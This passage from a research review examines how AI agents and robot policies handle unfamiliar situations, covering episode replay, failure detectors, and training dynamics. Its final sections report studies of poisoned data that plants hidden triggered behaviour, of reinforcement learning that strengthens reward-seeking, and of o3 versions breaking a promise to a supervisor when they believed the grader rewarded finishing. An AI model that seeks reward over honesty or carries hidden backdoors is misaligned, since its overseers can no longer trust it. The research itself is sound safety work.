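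Some of its success could still come from recognising old puzzles. Its written reasoning shows that it often identified four of the eight domains from their structure alone. For example, even with every name replaced, it could tell that it was playing Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes. But recognition doesn't seem to have made much difference. Its total fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the four domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the four it never recognised.

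Not every recent model does this well. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash solved about 97 percent of four sets of planning problems, some of them disguised, while GPT-5.4 did much worse without help from a planning system. An older open model, Qwen 2.5-72B, still depends heavily on names. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually replaced the names in 40 Blocksworld problems, and the share the model solved fell from 67.5 to 40 percent. It never declined to answer, but it produced more malformed actions and more actions that were impossible at that point in the plan. Such failures are dangerous in an agent because nothing in the output shows that the situation is unfamiliar.

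*MatheMagic* (2025) used a different kind of test, which changed the rules of arithmetic but kept the names. It gave models examples of the altered arithmetic, then checked how often they gave the answer that would be right under the ordinary rules. Even Qwen2.5 32B, which partly adapted, gave these ordinary answers more often than chance would explain. A model could make such errors by applying the ordinary rules from habit, so they don't show that it was recalling particular sums, and a model that follows rules can still fail in an unfamiliar situation by following the wrong one.

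### Proofs that nobody had written

A model that could only mix stored answers could not solve a problem that no one had solved before, but models have now done this many times. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, limits how far the number of primes below a given value can stray from a known estimate.

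The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Several separate checking programs accepted the proof, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis.

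Models have also solved many hard problems. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI system had solved before. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 percent for the model.

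A month later, OpenAI released *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with hundreds of results on open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI had given a model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them, 63 percent of which were full solutions. About a fifth of the results were counterexamples, which disprove a general statement by giving a case where it fails.

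These results refute the claim that a model can only copy or mix stored answers. No proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed to copy, and mixing failed attempts would not produce a proof that passes every check. Most of the 4,000 problems remained unsolved, but one valid proof with no stored counterpart is enough to refute the claim.

The results don't show where the individual steps came from. A model could recall each step from an earlier proof, adapt it slightly, and join many such steps in an order that nobody had tried. Human mathematicians also build new proofs from known methods. In the terms of case-based reasoning, such a model would be very capably combining parts of several cases, with a check to find the combinations that fail.

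Unreliable guesses can add up to a reliable result if the model can check them. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and a model guesses each step correctly half the time. If it writes all 20 without checking, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If it can check each step and guess again, it needs 40 guesses on average. Real proofs are harder, because a valid step may lead nowhere, but the example shows how models that still make mistakes at single steps can escape the exponential decline that Dziri and colleagues described.

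### The sceptical case in 2026

The sceptics' best argument is that people and earlier literature may have supplied more of these results than the announcements suggest. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, summarise several cautions from a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao. Companies announce successes more readily than failures and often don't disclose the cost. It is also hard to tell how much experts guided the work and how much of a solution was already in the literature. A model may reproduce a published proof, or it may recombine known results, which Tao accepts can be legitimate research.

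Some of these doubts apply to the Riemann proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's reporting that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, and that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which Alpöge steered the search towards a setting where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof therefore can't show what Claude would have done alone.

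Other tests allowed no human input. In October 2026 First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems and 24 hours. The best system solved nine, and GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open problems posed by, or in the tradition of, the mathematician Paul Erdős, and gave each of five models $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent and the others solved none. This rate is low, but the problems were open, the rules were the same for every model, and the score includes failures.

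Leaked answers don't seem to explain the FrontierMath scores either. OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, and Epoch AI holds back the rest. If GPT-5.4 Pro, an earlier model, had relied on leaked problems, it should have done better on the ones OpenAI could see. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved 25 percent of those and 55 percent of the ones held back.

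The objection about recombining known steps is harder to answer. First Proof's reviewers judged that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions gave adequate credit to earlier work, so it is difficult to trace where the steps came from. A stronger test would adapt the removal experiment by training a model without any text that uses a certain method. If the model reinvents the method when a proof needs it, it has more than a store of remembered steps.

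Sceptics can also point to evidence that smaller models still take shortcuts. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) finds that small models often answer arithmetic problems by copying a number from a certain position in their written reasoning. When the researchers shuffled the steps, two models kept 73 and 81 percent of their performance, even on newly generated problems. In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) studied how models choose the German word for "the", which depends on gender and grammatical case. Adjusting a model to change the word in one combination of gender and case often changed it in unrelated ones too. They conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations instead of the grammatical rule.

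This evidence is compatible with the new proofs because the same model can use a shortcut on one problem and reason carefully on another, and the largest models have more capacity and time to reason than those in the shortcut studies. But success in mathematics is only weak evidence about whether an agent's first action in an unfamiliar situation will be valid. A mathematician can discard a thousand failed proofs and lose only computing time, whereas an agent that deletes the wrong file or drives into an obstacle may not get a second attempt.

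## What happens when a language-model agent reuses stored episodes?

Some language-model agents store episodes, each consisting of a past task and the actions the agent took. When given a new task, such an agent tends to follow a similar episode closely, including any mistakes in it. Because the agent stores its episodes outside the model and looks them up for each new task, researchers can see which ones it used, and can change or delete them. The evidence suggests that agents replay episodes more than they blend them, although hardly anyone has tested what an agent does with two episodes that contradict each other.

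### From a stored episode to a new action

Suppose an agent in a simulated home has to heat an egg and put it on the dining table. A typical agent goes through a version of the four steps of case-based reasoning:

1. Retrieve: it converts the task description into a list of numbers, compares this with the lists for its stored tasks, and takes the few most similar episodes, such as one about heating a tomato.
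2. Reuse: it puts these episodes into the language model's prompt as examples, and the model writes the next action.
3. Revise: it carries out the action, reads the result, and may try something else if the action failed.
4. Retain: it stores the new episode.

The language model adapts the episodes as it writes, without explicit substitution rules like CHEF's, so it is harder to tell which parts it copied. Revision often comes only after the agent has acted. Some agents do not store new episodes. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), for example, uses a read-only memory. Other agents share their experience, as *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* describes, but this could spread one agent's mistakes to the rest.

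Agents also differ in what they store. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes raw records of what happened, corrected versions of those records, and general lessons drawn from several episodes.

### How closely do agents follow an episode?

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, compared the similarity of tasks with the similarity of the agents' outputs. They tested three agents, mostly using the model GPT-4o-mini:

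| Agent | Task | Episodes retrieved | Input similarity | Output similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | Write code to answer questions about hospital records | 4 | Similarity of the encoded questions | Score from a program that detects copied code |
| AgentDriver | Plan a car's path | 1 | Closeness of the car's state, goal and recent path | Closeness of the two paths |
| CIC-IoT Agent | Identify attacks on a network | 3 | Average relative difference between network measurements | Similarity of the encoded answers |

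For two paths $v_1$ and $v_2$, the output similarity is the Gaussian kernel $e^{-\|v_1 - v_2\|^2}$, so identical paths score 1.

In all three agents, the more similar a new task was to the retrieved one, the more similar the agent's output was to the retrieved output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following and describe the correlation as strong, but they give no coefficient. Their main plots show running averages, which can rise together simply because the memory is growing. Similar tasks also tend to have similar correct answers, so an agent that worked out every answer from scratch would show some correlation too. For the driving agent, the study's appendix defines output similarity by comparing the planned path with the correct one, which would measure accuracy rather than copying.

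Changing the stored episodes gives better evidence. When Xiong and colleagues added noise to the paths in the driving agent's initial memory, the agent's success rate dropped rapidly within 500 tasks, even though it stored no new episodes in that time.

*When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. For each task, the agent retrieved ten successful episodes from an earlier version of the interface, in which some commands had a different format. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the agent completed 72.4 percent of 134 tasks without these episodes and 20.1 percent with them.

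The outdated commands mattered more than the length of the retrieved text. Rewriting those commands, which took up 19 of 877 lines, raised success to 82.1 percent, while cutting the text from about 15,000 tokens to 2,000 raised it only to 23.1 percent. A 72-billion-parameter model was less affected, falling from 87.3 to 69.4 percent with the old episodes and recovering to 88.1 percent after the rewriting. Every stored episode had succeeded when the agent recorded it, so a check that admits only successes would not have caught the problem. The agents failed by replaying commands that no longer worked, which did not require mixing two episodes.

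### How a wrong episode spreads

If an agent copies a wrong episode and stores the result, its memory contains two wrong episodes. The agent may retrieve either one in a later task, so the error can spread even if it never retrieves the original again.

Errors compound in a chain of copies. If each copy has a 2 percent chance of introducing an error that all later copies inherit, the fiftieth copy has about a 36 percent chance of being correct. An agent that stores only correct episodes avoids this decline, because every copy then starts from a correct one.

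Xiong and colleagues compared several rules for what to store. In the strictest, they simulated human review by checking each result against the known answer. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent did correctly:

| What the agent stores | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its initial episodes | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every new episode as well | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
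| New episodes that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| New episodes that pass the strict check | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| The same, with unhelpful episodes deleted later | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

Storing every new episode was worse than storing none. To check whether errors in memory were responsible, the team reran the driving agent with the same retrieved situations but correct paths in place of the stored ones. The agent did better with the correct paths. This gap widened over time when the agent stored every episode or those a language model approved, and it narrowed under the strict check.

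The deletion rule in the last row removes episodes that the agent has retrieved several times with poor results on average. Xiong and colleagues found that the deleted episodes often came from similar tasks but led to dissimilar outputs, so they had been poor examples despite looking relevant. Adding a rule that deletes rarely retrieved episodes shrank the hospital agent's memory from 1,012 episodes to 248, and the agent got 42.9 percent of tasks correct.

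Both selection and deletion need a reliable judge. When a language model decided which episodes had been useful, deletion lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7 to 53.1 percent. The strict check works much better but requires the right answer, which an agent in an unfamiliar situation usually doesn't have.

### Errors that return in new lessons

Errors can also arise through general lessons. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, distinguish reusing an error from reproducing it. An agent that has stored the false lesson "search the cupboards before using the microwave" reuses the error when it retrieves the lesson and searches the cupboards. It reproduces the error if it later summarises that episode and stores a new lesson that again says to search the cupboards first.

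Deleting the original lesson removes neither the episode in which the agent followed it nor any lessons already drawn from that episode. In symbols, let $M$ be the stored episodes, $S$ the stored lessons and $R$ the lessons that the engineers delete. Afterwards,

$$S_{\text{new}} = S \setminus R, \qquad M_{\text{new}} = M$$

The error can therefore return the next time the agent summarises its episodes. To remove it completely, engineers would also have to delete the later lessons and either delete the affected episodes or keep them out of future summaries.

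Wang and colleagues looked for this pattern in their agents' logs. They flagged a lesson if tasks in which the agent retrieved it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than tasks in which it did not. For each new lesson, they checked whether the agent had seen a flagged lesson during the episodes it was drawn from. In most of the six settings, lessons drawn from such episodes were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But the study does not report group sizes, and the same pattern could arise if agents repeatedly retrieved the same lessons on difficult tasks and failed for other reasons.

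The main experiment compared ways of using memory on household tasks, online shopping and simple science experiments, with three language models. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, followed by a test on separate tasks with its memory frozen. These are the average success rates over the nine combinations of benchmark and model:

| Memory | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
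| Stored lessons | 49% |
| Stored episodes and lessons | 49% |
| Stored episodes | 54% |
| Stored episodes, with temporary lessons | 60% |

The agent in the last row can write a lesson for the current task but discards it afterwards. When the researchers changed this agent to keep its lessons, success fell in all four settings they tried. The largest fall was from 54.7 to 26.7 percent on ALFWorld with Llama-4-Scout, and the smallest was from 96.0 to 92.7 percent on the same tasks with Qwen3-Coder-Next. The comparison doesn't separate errors that the agent reproduced from errors that it reused. An agent that discards its lessons can also still reproduce errors, because the lessons' effects remain in its stored episodes.

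Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, report results that are hard to reconcile with this. The agents they tested depended heavily on raw episodes but often ignored the content of general lessons. Replacing episodes with unrelated ones greatly lowered performance on most tasks. In an agent that stored only lessons, however, corrupting the lessons or replacing them with meaningless symbols made little difference, although removing them altogether lowered success.

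If agents ignore lessons, false ones should do little damage. Results may differ between studies because some lessons were more specific than others. Zhao and colleagues found that many lessons were too vague to guide an action. Wang and colleagues ran a small test with detailed procedures. Their agent completed 40 percent of 30 tasks with correct procedures, 20 percent with incorrect ones and 23 percent with none. The content of the procedures clearly mattered, but the agent completed only about one fewer task with incorrect procedures than with none.

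### When retrieved episodes conflict

An agent that retrieves two conflicting episodes might follow one, merge their steps into a plan that can't run, or recognise the conflict and work out what to do. No study seems to have directly tested which of these happens.

The closest controlled experiment used small language models and much simpler tasks. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave models several worked examples of an unknown rule, such as an arithmetic operation, but made one example follow a different rule. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average, and it fell even when seven of the eight examples were correct.

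The models' answers mostly followed one rule. On the arithmetic task, when the wrong example turned a correct answer into an incorrect one, the new answer matched that example's rule 81 percent of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71 percent for Llama-3.2-3B. A blend would have matched neither rule. Both rules were detectable in the models' middle layers, and strong predictions appeared only in the late layers, so a model can represent two conflicting cases and still output one of them.

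That result may not apply to long plans. A short arithmetic answer gives an agent little opportunity to mix episodes, whereas an agent taking 20 actions could follow one episode for the first ten and another for the rest. Each step would look sensible, but the plan could fail, as the earlier travel plan did when both taxi rides depended on the same cash. Researchers could test this by giving an agent two successful episodes that use incompatible tools, then tracing each action in its new plan to one episode or the other.

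Related experiments suggest that agents don't reliably use reasoning to correct for bad memories. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) studied web agents with conflicting memories, though the memories seem to conflict with the task rather than with each other. Agents that followed the memory's advice at the first step succeeded 17 to 31 percent of the time, compared with 23 to 49 percent on the same tasks without memory. Of the runs that departed from the course the agent would have taken without memory, only 7 to 15 percent had returned to it by step 14.

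When an agent can't resolve a conflict, asking the user would be sensible. In tests with contradictory personal information, *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) found that agents were weakest at asking for clarification.

Engineers can also try to settle conflicts before storing anything. *Memory as Belief* (2026) instructs the model to trust successful episodes over failed ones when it writes lessons. This doesn't help if both episodes succeeded under different conditions, as a left swerve and a right swerve can.

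Retrieving more episodes gives an agent more evidence, but the episodes are also more likely to conflict. Using Wang and colleagues' temporary-lesson method, Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 86.0 percent of ALFWorld tasks with one retrieved episode, 96.0 percent with five and 91.3 percent with ten. The researchers suggest that performance fell between five and ten because less relevant episodes diluted the useful ones. Conflicts between episodes may also have contributed, but the experiment did not separate the two effects.

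### When stored cases help with new situations

Explicit cases can also help an agent cope with unfamiliar situations. Atzeni, Murugesan and colleagues (2021), in *Case-Based Reasoning for Better Generalization in Textual Reinforcement Learning*, showed this in text-based games where the player puts household objects in their proper places. Their agent stored actions that had led to a reward, along with the relevant part of the game's state. In a new state, it retrieved the most similar cases, kept the form of each action and substituted the objects now present. It then carried out the best-matching action that the game allowed. If the game allowed none of them, the agent used a trained neural network to choose an action.

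The team tested the agents on games that had no objects in common with the training games. At the hardest level, agents with cases scored on average 6 percent lower than on games with familiar objects, while agents without cases scored 35 percent lower. The best agent's score fell from 0.42 to 0.40 with cases, and from 0.34 to 0.23 without them. Even an agent that acted at random when it had no usable case scored 0.31 on the new games, higher than any of the neural networks alone.

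This agent adapted one case at a time, so it avoided blending, and it tried only actions that the game allowed. The games had new objects, but the actions had the same form as before, so the result doesn't show that stored cases help when a situation requires a new kind of action.

The method also depended on a good measure of similarity. The agent normally compressed each situation into a short code, so similar situations often shared most of their code. Without this compression, the memory filled with near-duplicates, and the agent needed as many steps on the hard new games as the networks that used no stored cases.

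Wang and colleagues (2026) extend this evidence to language-model agents. Stored episodes improved success on separate test tasks in all nine combinations of benchmark and model. With Gemma-4-31B on ALFWorld, for instance, success rose from 72.7 to 96.0 percent. But the test tasks were new tasks of familiar types, a milder change than a new kind of problem. *Memento* (2025) reports top-level results on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, from an agent that learns from stored cases while its language model stays fixed.

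An agent can also adapt to a new kind of task by adding episodes to its memory. Xiong and colleagues sorted the tasks of the hospital and driving agents into three groups and presented the groups one after another, so that the kind of task changed abruptly. With strict selection, performance generally stayed close to its level when the tasks were mixed, probably because the agents soon stored correct episodes of the new kind. The first few attempts after a change don't benefit from this, because all the stored episodes still come from the old tasks.

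Old episodes can still interfere after such a change. *When Memories Collide* finds that a minority of stored items causes most of the interference, which suggests that engineers could reduce it without erasing the whole memory. *LifeMem* (2026) groups episodes by the structure of their tasks and reports that learning new tasks less often made an agent worse at old ones.

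## Can unsafe actions in unfamiliar situations be predicted from the nearest training cases?

The nearest training cases can be used to predict some unsafe actions but not others. They are useful when two of them resemble the new situation about equally but contain different actions, because a policy that averages those actions may take an unsafe one in between. They are much less useful when an agent confidently follows one wrong case, and may not help at all when its behaviour comes from a general tendency, such as continuing a task whatever the consequences.

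It therefore matters whether an agent is blending memorized cases, replaying one of them, following a learned rule or acting from a general disposition. Suppose a robot arm has demonstrations of reaching for a cup 10 and 20 centimetres away, and the cup is now 15 or 30 centimetres away.

| Way of acting | Cup at 15 cm | Cup at 30 cm | Further from training | Measurement that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
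| Blend | Reaches 15 cm | Reaches 20 cm at most | The action shifts gradually but stays between remembered ones | Retrain without one neighbour and see whether the action moves towards the others |
| Replay | Reaches 10 or 20 cm | Reaches 20 cm | The action stays the same, then jumps to another remembered one | Distance from the action to the closest recorded one |
| Learned rule | Reaches 15 cm | Reaches 30 cm | The action keeps changing as the task requires, until the rule stops holding | Accuracy beyond the range of the cases |
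| General disposition | A cautious arm slows down | A cautious arm stops | The same tendency appears even in unrelated tasks | Keep the task the same and change what the agent believes about it |

Engineers need to test one position between the training cases and another beyond them, because neither test alone can separate a blend, a replay and a rule. At 15 centimetres, a blend and a rule produce the same reach, and at 30 centimetres, a blend and a replay both fall short by at least 10 centimetres. The tests also need to be close to the situation of interest, because one policy can blend its demonstrations where they are dense and replay them where they are sparse.

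### When the neighbours disagree

A simple warning sign is the amount by which the neighbours' actions differ. The calculation below is an illustration, not an established safety test. If the neighbours have actions $a_i$ and weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, the weighted mean and variance are

$$\bar a = \sum_i w_i\,a_i, \qquad V = \sum_i w_i\,(a_i - \bar a)^2 = \sum_i w_i\,a_i^2 - \bar a^2$$

For a car with two remembered swerves, −1 and +1, both squares are 1, so the variance is $1 - \bar a^2$:

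| Weight on −1 | Weight on +1 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.19 |

If the car must swerve at least half a metre to miss the obstacle, an alarm that goes off whenever the variance exceeds 0.75 flags every blend that would cause a collision, and no others.

The alarm works this well only because the example has two opposite manoeuvres and a known obstacle. For the arm that has learned to reach 10 and 20 centimetres, equal weights give a mean of 15 centimetres and a variance of 25 square centimetres. The neighbouring cases differ widely, but their average is exactly right for a cup at 15 centimetres. Because the variance measures only how much the cases differ, engineers have to check separately whether the average is a valid action.

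The variance also can't be used to detect a confident replay of the wrong case. Suppose the weights fall off with distance $d$ as $e^{-d}$ before normalization, as in the k-NN policy for LIBERO. One case then has 95 percent of the weight if it is about 2.9 units closer than the other. The distances could be 0.1 and 3.0, or 100 and 102.9. In the second situation neither case is relevant, but the variance is 0.19 both times, because any distance the neighbours share cancels during normalization. Detecting this failure requires a separate test of how far away the nearest case is. The rank gap, which tests for gradient directions absent from training, is one such test, though it is probably not very informative in a large network.

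Distance can also miss failures, as with the robot that reached for a missing bottle of salad dressing. Most of the image was unchanged, so the nearest cases would have been close by and in full agreement about reaching, and neither distance nor disagreement would have triggered a warning. In such cases, engineers need to test whether the changed features alter the required action. A distance score treats a missing bottle and a new shadow alike unless the features it uses distinguish them.

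### Distance warnings on real and simulated robots

He and colleagues tested their lookup table's warning flag on the same seven altered scenes as the diffusion policy. If the best match falls below a similarity threshold, the robot makes a safe fallback movement. The cup was always at a training position, so the memory always contained a suitable movement.

Using only the camera images, the table flagged all seven scenes at a threshold of 0.9. At 0.75 it flagged two and retrieved the correct demonstration for the other five, so at least five of the seven alarms at 0.9 were unnecessary. When the comparison also included the position of the robot's hand, the table flagged five scenes at 0.9. He and colleagues note that the threshold needed careful tuning. Seven scenes are too few to estimate how often the flag would miss a real failure.

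In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) measured missed failures and false alarms on five tasks, two of them with real robots. To make their diffusion and flow policies fail, they changed, for example, block size, target position or the starting shape of a rope. Their detector, FIPER, combines two scores.

The first score measures how unfamiliar the observation is. FIPER trains one network to reproduce the outputs of a fixed, random network on observations from successful runs, so their outputs differ when an observation is unlike those. The second score measures how scattered the policy's actions are by estimating the entropy of a batch of action chunks drawn for the same observation.

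Römer and colleagues use entropy because variance is misleading when there are several good actions. Suppose a good policy passes an obstacle at −1 half the time and at +1 the other half, while an erratic policy spreads its actions evenly from −1 to +1. The good policy has the larger variance, 1 compared with 1/3. But if the range is divided into ten bins, the good policy uses two of them, which gives an entropy of 1 bit, and the erratic policy uses all ten, which gives 3.3 bits. Using the variance of the neighbours' actions as an alarm has the same weakness when the policy picks one mode instead of averaging.

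The table gives averages over the five tasks. The first row shows an earlier method that measures the distance from the current observation to the nearest cluster of observations from successful runs. Its detection rate follows from the reported accuracy.

| Warning | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest cluster | About 98% | 76% |
| FIPER, either score high | 93% | 57% |
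| FIPER, both scores high | 91% | 35% |
| FIPER, both scores high, stricter threshold | 72% | 16% |

Distance alone flagged nearly every failure, but mostly because it flagged nearly every run. Policies can handle many unfamiliar scenes, and the distance score didn't distinguish these from the scenes that led to failure. Raising an alarm only when the actions were also scattered halved the false alarms and missed only a few more failures.

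Even a 35 percent false alarm rate is high for a robot that usually succeeds. If 10 runs in 100 fail, FIPER would catch about nine of them but also stop about 32 good runs, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct. On average, its correct alarms came 30 percent of the way through the longest allowed run. That may be early enough to stop a robot that is slowly misfolding a rope, but too late if an arm's first movement hits something.

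Performance also varied by task. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, FIPER scored 0.96 for pushing a chair and 0.66 for sorting blocks. The distance to the nearest cluster scored 0.50 for pushing a chair but 0.75 for stacking blocks, slightly better than FIPER. Each policy was trained for a single task, so these results may not carry over to large VLAs.

### What the guarantees cover

Detectors of this kind often come with a statistical guarantee from a method called conformal prediction. Engineers record the highest warning score in each of several calibration runs and set the alarm threshold from those values. Suppose they have nine successful runs and use the highest of the nine scores as the threshold. If a new successful run comes from the same distribution, its highest score is equally likely to hold any of the ten ranks, so it exceeds the threshold at most one time in ten. *Uncertainty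 Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets thresholds for large robot policies similarly, at the 90th percentile of the calibration scores.

The guarantee limits false alarms, not missed failures. Römer and colleagues calibrate on successful runs because producing failures on purpose is often dangerous, but successful runs don't show how high the score rises in a failing one. The guarantee also doesn't cover the threshold that caught 91 percent of failures, because that threshold sets a separate limit for each moment of a run, which gives a long run many chances to cross it.

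*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) derives the same kind of limit on the false-alarm rate for another detector, but the limit holds only if the test run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs. A new kind of scene breaks that condition, so the limit applies only to familiar runs, where engineers need the detector least.

FIPER's combined rule can also miss a failure in which every sampled action follows the same wrong demonstration, because the entropy is then low and the rule raises no alarm, however strange the observation is. The 91 percent detection rate suggests that most failures in these tasks involved scattered actions at some stage. But a robot's sampled actions can agree on a wrong movement at first and scatter only after that movement has taken the robot somewhere unfamiliar, so an alarm halfway through a run doesn't show what caused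 the first mistake.

### Tracing an action to its training examples

A more ambitious approach is to identify which training examples caused an action, then use them to predict how the agent would behave if its training data changed. The kernel sum identifies those examples for a finished training run, but it can't in general predict the effect of changing the data, because each example's contribution depends on the others.

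For example, a robot might have to set how much it slows down, from 0 (full speed) to 1 (walking pace). Its input $x_1$ is 1 in the loading bay and 0 elsewhere, and its input $x_2$ is 1 on a wet floor and 0 on a dry one. Its output is $u_1 x_1 + u_2 x_2$, and training finds the smallest weights that fit the data. The engineers want to know what the robot will do on a wet floor outside the loading bay, where its output is $u_2$.

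| Training examples | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | Slowing on a wet floor elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet loading bay, slows down | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dry loading bay, full speed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first example alone doesn't show whether the place or the water was the reason to slow down, so the robot gives them equal weight. The second example, in which a robot drives at full speed, rules out the place. On its own, this example has no effect on the robot's speed on a wet floor elsewhere, but adding it to the first doubles how much the robot slows there.

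A search of the nearest cases would miss the dry loading bay's effect on the output for a wet floor elsewhere. Under the product kernel that corresponds to this model, the two have a similarity of exactly 0, so the dry loading bay contributes nothing to that output directly. It affects the output by raising the other example's coefficient from 0.5 to 1.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a harmful effect of this kind in *Homeopathic Learning*. They studied poisoned training data, which can give a model a hidden bad behaviour that appears only under a certain condition. In several settings, including language models and a small image classifier, the poisoned examples had little effect alone, but the behaviour appeared when the researchers added contrasting clean examples. They propose that, much as in the wet-floor example, the clean data let the model link the behaviour to the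 condition instead of to the task as a whole.

A safety team that audits each batch of data separately could therefore find nothing wrong with either and still train an unsafe model. Removing the examples most similar to a failure is also unreliable, because the contrast that made those examples influential may come from data that look harmless.

Tracing can still help identify the training examples behind a behaviour if engineers check the candidates by retraining. The research institute Ai2, which publishes the data and tools it uses to train its models, described such a project in September 2026. The company Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour in a language model to individual training examples, then tested targeted fixes that kept the broader gains in ability.

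### Tendencies that carry over to new tasks

The case-based account fits behavioural cloning best, because each training example contains an action to copy. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. On a rival account, such agents acquire general tendencies that shape what they do in settings unlike any in their training.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with agents that learned to find an object of a certain shape and colour in a maze. Some agents trained on one goal and others on two goals in succession. They then put two objects in a maze, usually in combinations absent from training, and recorded which one each agent reached first. They tested 276 pairs, with 100 runs per pair.

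If the agents had acted erratically, no simple description would have fitted their choices. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the choice between objects $A$ and $B$ as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)}}$$

An agent that picks $A$ over $B$ 73 percent of the time, and $B$ over $C$ 73 percent of the time, should pick $A$ over $C$ 88 percent of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agents picked more often in 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs. Training had not required the agents to be consistent about such pairs.

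Similarity to past goals partly explains this. Agents tended to pursue objects that shared features with their training goals, and shape usually mattered more than colour. But a list of training cases would not be enough to predict the agents' choices. When two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change an agent's preferences considerably, and preferences from the first stage often survived the second. The mazes are far simpler than the settings of current language-model agents, so the result mainly shows that consistent behaviour can extend well outside training.

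Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a tendency that nobody meant to reward. Suppose half of an agent's training runs ignore a warning message and press on, and these finish the task 80 percent of the time, while the cautious runs finish 60 percent of the time. The reward depends only on finishing. If each behaviour becomes more common in proportion to its reward, the share of runs that press on rises from 50 to 57 percent after one round of training and to about 95 percent after ten. The Price equation from evolutionary biology gives the change in each round:

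$$\Delta \bar s = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r, s)}{\bar r}$$

Here $s$ is 1 for a run with the trait and 0 for a run without it, $r$ is the reward, and the bars denote averages. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a version of this equation to track traits during language model training. It first illustrates the effect with a simulated agent with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions per prompt. Traits that were positively correlated with the reward became more common and negatively correlated ones became rarer, although the reward function included none of them.

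Teun van der Weij and colleagues have begun to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, using a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, introduced in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Diverse training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to propose that it makes an agent more likely to seek reward itself, because working out what the grader rewards may help in all of 100 environments, while a trick that works in only one helps only there. If that is right, broadening the training data, which helped robots to stop replaying fixed movements, could strengthen a different unsafe tendency in agents trained by reinforcement learning.

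### Measuring a disposition

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure one such tendency. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, while the other set reversed these preferences.

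Each copy then faced a coding task in which it could either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the work. These are the rates at which the copies broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Grader believed to reward finishing | Grader believed to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

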